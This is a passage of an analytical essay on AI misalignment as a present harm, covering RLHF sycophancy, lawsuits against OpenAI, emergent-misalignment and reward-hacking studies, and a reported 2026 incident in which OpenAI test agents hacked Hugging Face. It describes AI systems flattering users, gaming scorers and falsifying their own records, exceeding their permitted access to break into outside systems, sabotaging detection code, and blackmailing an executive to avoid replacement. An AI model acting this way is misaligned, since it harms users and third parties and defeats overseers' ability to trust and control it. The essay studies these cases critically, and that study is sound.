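At the time, researchers who worried about misalignment mostly imagined systems that act in the physical world, such as cleaning robots. Some thought a system that only wrote text could do little damage. Kenton and colleagues, all then at DeepMind, disagreed, because people act on what they read. They mention a group of doctors who tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients and found that it answered "Should I kill myself?" with "I think you should."

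They attribute such behaviour to *misspecification*, a gap between what designers want and what they build. The gap can come from prejudice and mistakes in the training data, from the training procedure, or from users bringing the system a situation its designers never considered.

Kenton and colleagues consider intent hard to ascribe to AI systems, so they define deception by its effects, as Bengio and colleagues later did. Roughly, a system deceives someone if its output leads the person to act as if something false were true, and the person's response benefits the system. The benefit can simply be a higher score in training. A chatbot therefore deceives a user if it praises a hopeless business plan and earns a better rating for it, but not if it gets a date wrong and gains nothing. Their definition of manipulation is similar. They admit it is broad enough to include jokes and plot twists.

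### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is the best-understood example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can produce it in four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).
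3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them.
4. The training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Flattery can enter at the first step, when people choose between answers. Suppose they choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a difference in scores of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the penalty has a strength of 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of flattery by e<sup>0.405/0.1</sup>, or about 58. A model that used to flatter half the time would now do so about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training usually stops well short of the optimum, but they show how a mild preference among raters can lead a model to flatter almost all the time.

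None of these steps requires the model to want approval. The developers wanted good answers but rewarded answers that people liked, and the two only usually overlap. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. In one experiment they describe, a model learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly but people rated poorly.

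In a 2023 paper, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models", Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five commercial chatbots they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, the chatbots tended to praise a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers also analysed 15,000 human choices between answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

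However, approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly against a reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Their model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, perhaps because people agree with each other so often in ordinary text.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon posted conversations in which the updated model praised absurd business ideas and supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

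OpenAI explained what had happened in a post titled "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy". The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It believed that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make the problem worse, so the episode doesn't show how much the buttons alone contributed.

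OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model anyway. It later promised to treat behavioural problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

This is the clearest case of misalignment in a mass-market product, because the developer identified the faulty reward and rejected the result. But the account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake.

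Complaints that GPT-4o was too agreeable continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. When the company replaced the model with GPT-5 that August, many users protested, and it quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI removed the model from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

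### What the lawsuits allege

Families and former users have accused OpenAI of much worse harm than bad business advice. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases so that one judge could handle them. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that coordination does not settle whether the allegations are true. The growing number of cases does not settle it either.

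The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the death and points out that its terms of service forbid asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

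Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused or reinforced delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his estate's claim that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two plaintiffs in suits from October 2026 blame months of manipulation by ChatGPT for what their side calls "AI-induced psychosis".

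The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February 2026. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. IBTimes UK describes the allegations as unproven and contested.

The dates show that the sycophantic update cannot explain all of these deaths. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released it, and Soelberg and Wan died months after OpenAI withdrew it. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the consumer app. His father alleges that ChatGPT steered its conversations with Mathias about philosophy towards death. If the families are right, the fault was more lasting than a single bad update and may have been present in more than one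 model.

Some of the suits concern misuse instead. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. If the allegation is true, the system did what its user asked. OpenAI calls Adam Raine's conversations "misuse", but in his case the user was the person who needed protecting.

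By December 2026, whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service was still central to the coordinated cases. Strict product liability covers only products, and it can apply even to a company that took reasonable care. In April a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's suit continue alongside one brought for the estate of Soelberg's mother, but he ruled on whether the two suits could run at the same time, not on what ChatGPT had done.

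A case against another company, Character Technologies, offers limited guidance. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the case did not establish whether a chatbot had caused a death. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court determined that the company's chatbot was a product, but Mondaq considers the question still open.

### What doctors and experimenters have found

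Clinicians who report harm from chatbots, unlike plaintiffs, are not seeking damages. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and identified 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions.

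Such reports show that some people become ill, or more ill, while using chatbots heavily. They can't show how often the chatbot is responsible, since a person who is becoming psychotic may also start using a chatbot all night. The Danish search could also have missed cases, because it found only those where a doctor or nurse had mentioned the chatbot in the notes.

OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the figure measures how many people a bad answer could reach.

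Experiments can test whether chatbots cause harm, but only for milder harms. In "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence", Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the system more.

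The experiments measured short-term effects on what people said they would do, and these effects are much less severe than psychosis. Together with the GPT-4o update, they are still enough to count misalignment as a present harm, because training on approval produces a behaviour that worsens people's judgement. The suicides and delusions may be far more serious examples, but that is still an allegation. The experiments also suggest that sycophancy is hard to eliminate because the people it misleads tend to reward it.

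### Bad code and bad character

Other research shows that a small change in training can worsen seemingly unrelated behaviour. In the 2025 paper "Emergent Misalignment", Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to relieve boredom. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it suggested dangerous activities and wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions, about 6% of the modified model's answers were misaligned.

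A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. A model trained on the same insecure code did not become significantly misaligned either when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on the assistant in the examples secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

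Shanahan's account of role play fits these findings well. A network trained to predict the output of a treacherous programmer may become more likely to continue other conversations as a treacherous character would. OpenAI researchers found some support for this in "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", also from 2025. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters and showed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

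Later experiments made the effect stronger and showed that it did not depend on code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. When Betley's team published its work in *Nature* in January 2026, it reported rates of up to 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1.

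In all these studies, researchers deliberately chose harmful training examples. A November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary product development, because it trained a model on real programming tasks from the company's training process. The researchers gave the model documents describing how to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on ones they had picked because cheating was possible. The model learned *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose, such as making a program exit early so that the test software records a pass.

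The model then misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on some tasks where it could take actions. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable was much simpler and worked better. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

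These laboratory experiments do not explain the deaths in the lawsuits, but they make it hard to regard misalignment as a collection of separate bugs. A company that checks only the skill it has just changed may miss damage to the model's other behavior.

### Misaligned system or defective product

Most of the plaintiffs' lawyers describe ChatGPT as a defective product, which they can do without the word "misalignment". National Law Review singles out "sycophantic design" as one of the alleged defects. A critic who distrusts talk of machine goals may prefer to speak of a defective product, since that keeps attention on the company.

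If the problem is misalignment, sycophancy should appear wherever developers train on approval, even at careful companies, and should return after a fix that leaves the reward unchanged. Sharma and colleagues' finding that assistants from three companies were sycophantic supports this. If the problem is an ordinary commercial defect, harm should depend more on what a company knew, how much it tested and what it stood to gain. OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts supports this. Neither piece of evidence counts against the other explanation, because a training method can be generally unreliable and a company can also use it carelessly.

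A chatbot can harm its users while behaving as its developer wanted. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. If the states can prove this, the system was misaligned with its users but not with its developer. Kenton and colleagues limited their paper to accidents, so their account would not cover this case.

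The Wan family's lawyers also argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and deliberately reserved it for copyright. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but they give the guidance on medical advice less authority. A model could follow such rules perfectly and still be a defective product.

Companies also choose to give chatbots a human-like design. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish this design from the human tendency to see minds in machines. They argue that people who know they are talking to a computer may still respond as if it had a human-like mind. If so, an "I am an AI" notice gives little protection to someone who already believes the chatbot is alive, and removing its first-person talk of feelings might help more.

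OpenAI has used a deflationary description in its own defence. In a dispute over legal advice, it told a court that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool that relies on statistics", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). The DAIR authors start from much the same description and conclude that the builders are accountable, so calling a system a mere tool evidently doesn't settle who is liable for the damage. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product in other cases, including suits over a mass shooting in Florida, as Emily Field reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

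People who see these failures as misalignment look for remedies in training. Developers could reward advice that users still approve of a month later, or have someone outside the conversation judge it, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. People who see the failures as product defects want compensation, warnings, age checks and the withdrawal of products that can't be made safe. These remedies can conflict. If nobody knows how to train a safe companion chatbot for lonely teenagers, a researcher may want to keep studying the problem, while product law gives a company reason to stop selling the chatbot in the meantime.

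Liability also doesn't cover some harms. Mondaq cites a ruling that product liability claims in New York require physical injury, which led a court to dismiss a suit over gambling addiction. Under such a rule, someone might have no claim if a chatbot flattered him into cutting off all his friends.

In practice the remedies overlap a good deal. In California, a plaintiff can show that a design is defective by showing that its risks outweigh its benefits, and courts then consider whether a safer design was feasible. To prove that a less sycophantic ChatGPT was feasible, a plaintiff needs the kind of research that Sharma and colleagues did. Researchers need companies to use their results, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a strong reason to do so. Plaintiffs and researchers would both favour testing for sycophancy before each release and withdrawing a model that fails, which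 is roughly what OpenAI promised after April 2025.

### From a flattering chatbot to a catastrophe

Sycophancy comes from rewarding people's approval as a stand-in for what developers want, and arguments about catastrophe rely on the same mechanism. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problem may become harder as systems improve, because they may exploit a faulty measure more efficiently and leave people less time to intervene. Approval also becomes a worse measure when people can't judge the work. Few users could find a hidden flaw in a long program, though most can recognise excessive praise for a poem.

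OpenAI's tests missed the fault in the GPT-4o update, but it appeared in everyday conversation, so users noticed it within days. A fault that appeared only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed for much longer.

The chatbot cases differ from loss of control in other ways. A chatbot that only writes text does harm through a person who reads the text and acts on it, and that person might stop. The chatbot does not keep working towards a result after the conversation ends, even if the same subject comes up again the next day because of saved memories. When OpenAI withdrew the update, the software did nothing to prevent it. Under the definition of loss of control, people stayed in control throughout.

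Chatbot failures also differ from extinction in scale. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so a fault that affects one user in 100,000 could hurt thousands. But these would be separate injuries, and society could still investigate them, compensate the victims and change the product. Extinction would require a different kind of failure, not just more cases of sycophancy.

GPT-4o's users resisted its removal. The model didn't plan this, and nothing suggests that it could have, but people defend a system that pleases them, and this can make it harder for a company to withdraw the system. That is a modest reason to doubt that people will always switch off a system once they know it is harmful. It is much weaker evidence that a system would try to stop them. Evidence for that has to come from agents that can act on other computers.

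## AI agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Some people see the break-in as proof that misalignment already harms outsiders, while others blame OpenAI for carelessness and object to calling its software "rogue".

Most of the facts come from two reports dated 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account of the incident. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

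### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

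Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

The agents could communicate because they all used the same internal service for installing software, and some discovered that they could leave notes there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the service between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

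Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring software would check how they had obtained a flag and disqualify cheats. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and began searching Hugging Face for records of similar tests that might show how it worked.

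METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and were not hostile to Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

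About 700 agents took part in the attack. They included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied passwords, private data and four private code repositories. They also used login details that other people had accidentally exposed online and broke into a test system belonging to another company's customer. Agents broke into OpenAI's research systems as well. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

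Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, despite several hints. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

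### What the agents wrote

METR could read the agents' chains of thought as well as their commands. In the samples it examined, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied.

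The models could produce text that correctly identified a limit, but this only occasionally changed what they did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

Some agents also ran risky experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help others on the board. This is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it suspects the habit carried over to channels OpenAI had never approved.

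In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer. METR found little sign of attempts to deceive people, though it could not rule them out.

METR's investigation had serious limits. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They caught it making errors and acknowledge that it could have misled them. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse.

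METR describes its findings with words such as "believed" and "altruism". These words are convenient, but the transcripts show only what the systems wrote and did. An agent may write about helping its peers without caring about anyone.

### Other incidents

Anthropic has had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models.

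These cases show that the problem extends beyond one company or one test, but they are harder to interpret than the Hugging Face case. If a misconfigured test presents a real company as a practice target, an agent that attacks it may have followed its instructions exactly. In the Hugging Face case, the instructions are known, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking them.

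### The case for calling it misalignment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The word "misaligned" fits if the actions reflect a tendency rather than a single lapse.

OpenAI traced similar behaviour back to training. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. The training procedure rewarded the result, which made such methods more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. As in sycophancy, the developer rewarded something it could measure, and the system learned to get it in a way the developer didn't want.

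Some people object that the agents only did what OpenAI had asked, which was to pass the test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that this is true in a sense but argues that it misses the point. Most warnings about misalignment concern systems that pursue an assigned result by unacceptable means. The invented museum agent was also carrying out its assigned task when it started a hidden copy of its job.

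The intrusion injured no one and its main victim was a company, so the harm was modest compared with the deaths that families blame on chatbots. But its cause is much clearer, because logs from both companies connect OpenAI's agents to it. A court may never establish how far ChatGPT contributed to a suicide. The intrusion is therefore good evidence that misalignment can harm third parties now, even though it happened in a test rather than in a product.

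It is less clear whether the incident was a loss of control. Platformer writes that OpenAI lost control of its models, but OpenAI could still stop them and did so once it discovered what they were doing. However, the discovery came nine days after the main attack began, and until then OpenAI's ability to stop the models was of little use. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

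### The case for blaming the company

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks basic engineering would have prevented the incident. In her view, attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and advertise the models' power. Outside researchers interviewed by Scientific American also thought OpenAI had confined the agents poorly, though one, Saxe, said he didn't know the details of the set-up.

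The Contrarian argues that talk of AI "agency" creates what the writer Dan Davies calls an *accountability sink*, an arrangement that passes blame along until nobody can be held responsible. On this view, OpenAI built a weapon, removed the safety catch and fired it, then presented the result as a mysterious creature it had discovered. The Contrarian accepts that the attack showed the technology is dangerous, but objects that people discussed what the technology might decide to do instead of what its makers had done.

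Eryk Salvaggio makes the most detailed deflationary case in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests. He calls groups of agents "stochastic flocks" because each agent is, in his view, still a stochastic parrot. He points out that "1,200 agents" mostly means one model run 1,200 times, so hundreds of them joining an attack is nothing like hundreds of people independently deciding to commit a crime. In his account, OpenAI optimised a model to find ways around obstacles, gave it impossible tasks and left it a route to the internet, so the company should have expected the model to find that route.

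In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) blames journalists and researchers as well. He thinks they repeated the industry's account of its own power and then exaggerated it, for instance by writing that the agents had formed "civilizations". He also complains that METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards to find out whether the agents overcame strong or weak restrictions.

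The critics are right to object to the word "rogue", which suggests a system that used to obey and then rebelled. OpenAI's own evidence is that the agents did more of what training had rewarded. The missed warnings also make it hard to describe the attack as an unforeseeable accident. Salvaggio's point about copies seems right too, but it should increase worry about misalignment, because a fault in one model can appear in hundreds of agents at once.

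The suggestion that the incident was a marketing stunt is much weaker. Platformer replies that police became involved and that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days, which makes the company look bad. An expert in Live Science argues more reasonably that companies' incentive to make their models look capable is a reason to separate the findings from the publicity, but doesn't make the findings untrue.

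### Which facts are in dispute

Several statements on both sides go beyond the evidence in the two August reports or conflict with it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Salvaggio: OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms. | OpenAI removed its filters for hacking requests and did not use the other safeguards in its products. METR understands that neither model was a special version trained to comply with every request. |
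| Salvaggio: The agents had no way to quit, and OpenAI did not monitor them. | Agents could end a run by submitting an answer, though they expected to fail. OpenAI had monitoring tools, but its staff did not grasp what the early alerts meant. |
| Higgins: The agents coordinated as instructed. | OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other. It had trained its models to collaborate in other settings. |
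| The Contrarian: OpenAI hired METR. | METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. |
| OpenAI: The agents were looking for solutions online. | METR found that information about the scorer was a more important motive. |

None of these corrections changes the basic account of events. Both sides accept that the agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, that impossible tasks and weak confinement contributed, and that OpenAI designed and ran the test. They mostly disagree about whether calling the system misaligned excuses OpenAI.

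A company that rewards a system for getting around obstacles and then tests it behind a weak barrier has made two mistakes. Khlaaf may well be right that a stronger barrier would have protected Hugging Face. But it would not have removed the model's tendency to get around obstacles, which is in its weights and would remain wherever the company used the model next.

OpenAI's later experiments give some support to both readings. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that the company could have prevented most of the trouble by choosing different instructions, and it is evidence against a fixed urge to escape. But these are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If, hypothetically, 5%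 of 20,000 agents misbehaved, the reduction would cut the number of offenders from 1,000 to 10. Ten may still be too many, since a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others went on to use.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Laboratory tests had already produced harmful behaviour from agents, under more controlled but less realistic conditions. In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry. Emails in its inbox then showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal.

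Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models used blackmail. Instructions not to do such things reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

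The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. It placed the secret and the threat close together and left the model few other options, so a model might produce blackmail because that is how such a story usually continues, as Shanahan's account of role play would suggest. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. This difference makes the rates particularly hard to interpret. The model may behave worse when it believes the stakes are real, or it may be more likely both to treat the story as real and to blackmail the executive in runs where it follows the plot closely.

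### The comparison with talking apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised this kind of research in "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025). Several of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they did not dismiss the risk. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

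The ape researchers had reported striking anecdotes. For instance, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, which some took for an invented word. She might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing copied what the teachers had just signed. The researchers had wanted to find language, and their studies had too few controls to keep that from biasing their conclusions.

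Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They thought it relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described the models' output in terms that assumed humanlike intentions. They wanted researchers to state in advance what would count as scheming and to compare scheming with simpler explanations. They did not conclude that scheming was impossible or not worth studying.

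These criticisms apply only partly to the blackmail tests, which measured rates across many models and included a control. They apply more strongly to conclusions about what the models wanted, because the scenario had such an obvious plot.

In the Hugging Face incident, nobody led the agents towards attacking another company the way Nim's teachers had led him. OpenAI built the test to measure hacking and did not want such an attack. But the incident was a single episode without a control group, however many transcripts it produced. METR also chose its examples with the help of an AI system that tended to adopt the agents' point of view. A sceptic can reasonably accept the record of what the agents did and still distrust the descriptions of their motives.

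### Weighing a goal against a harm

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (November 2026), Jaipersaud and Creager try to replace anecdotes with a measurement. They reduce cases like the blackmail scenario to a common choice, in which a model can either do something harmful and keep its assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. They present this choice in different ways, from a short question with two possible answers to a simulated mailbox that the model has to search for the facts.

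They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave it many pairs of goals and asked which would be worse to lose, and many pairs of actions and asked which was more harmful. They used the answers to place every goal on one scale and every harm on another. The scales agreed with the model's choices for 99% of the goal pairs and 98% of the harm pairs. They then tested whether the scales could predict the model's choices when a goal conflicted with a harm. A simple combination of the two scores explained over half of the variation in the model's choices in conflicts they had held back from the analysis. The model was more likely to choose the harmful action when the goal was more important, and less likely when the harm was more serious.

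Jaipersaud and Creager also separate two reasons why a model might rarely do harm:

rate of harmful actions = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 8 of 100 runs. It might have reached a decision every time and refused in the other 92 runs. Or it might have got lost in the mailbox 90 times and chosen harm in 8 of the remaining 10. Both would appear in a safety report as 8%, but the second case is far more worrying, because a more capable version might get lost less often and so do harm more often.

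In the simulated environments, low rates of bad behaviour came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision. The rate fell as the model had to discover more of the situation for itself, and rose when it had to respond by using a tool instead of writing freely. Adding a fictional story moved the model towards refusal, though results in the most dangerous conflicts stayed roughly the same. This last result counts against the view that a dramatic story produces the bad behaviour.

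The findings come from one fairly old model, so the same pattern may not hold for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The findings also do not show that the model cares about its goals. Jaipersaud and Creager define a preference by how likely each choice is, so their method works equally well for a system with no inner life, and a deflationist could use it too.

### What the deflationary view predicted

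Bender and Koller wrote about systems that complete text and made no forecast about agents. Someone who inferred from their work that language models have no goals in any sense, including goal-directed behaviour, would have expected an agent with an impossible task to stop or drift into nonsense. The incident, in which an agent looked for another route, shared its findings and kept going for days, is strong evidence against that prediction, but not against the view that models lack consciousness or don't grasp meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

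Salvaggio's version of the view fits these cases much better. He says that developers now reward models for text that leads to answers they can check, so the models have moved beyond repeating patterns from their original training data. He accepts that agents succeed at tasks. An agent may be a parrot in his sense and still show goal-directed behaviour, so his account gives no reason to call misalignment negligible. He also writes that what these systems do is worth worrying about.

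The Contrarian argues that the agents sounded like hackers simply because developers had designed them to reproduce that kind of talk. This may explain their excited tone and jargon, but it doesn't explain why their commands worked on 41 servers.

A more informative test would be to rerun the experiment in a sealed copy of the original environment and tell half of the agents, truthfully, that nobody would check how they had obtained their flags. If the agents were steering towards a passing score, most of those told this should submit their flags and leave the simulated Hugging Face alone. If they were mainly continuing a hacker story, the information should make little difference. They might also carry on in order to help other agents, which would suggest that training had taught them something more general than passing tests.

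Another test would show whether the escapes came from bad confinement or misalignment. Researchers could seal the environment properly and count attempted escapes instead of successful ones. They could give some agents solvable tasks and let others earn full marks by reporting that a task is impossible. If the attempts stopped, OpenAI's test design would be mostly to blame. If agents kept trying when they had an honest way to finish, and did the same in ordinary work for customers, better barriers would limit the damage but not fix the cause.

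Researchers would also need to look at the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The critics have good reason to support one, because it would also show what the developer rewarded and when its staff could have known about the behaviour.

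## Whether attention to extinction risk crowds out present harms

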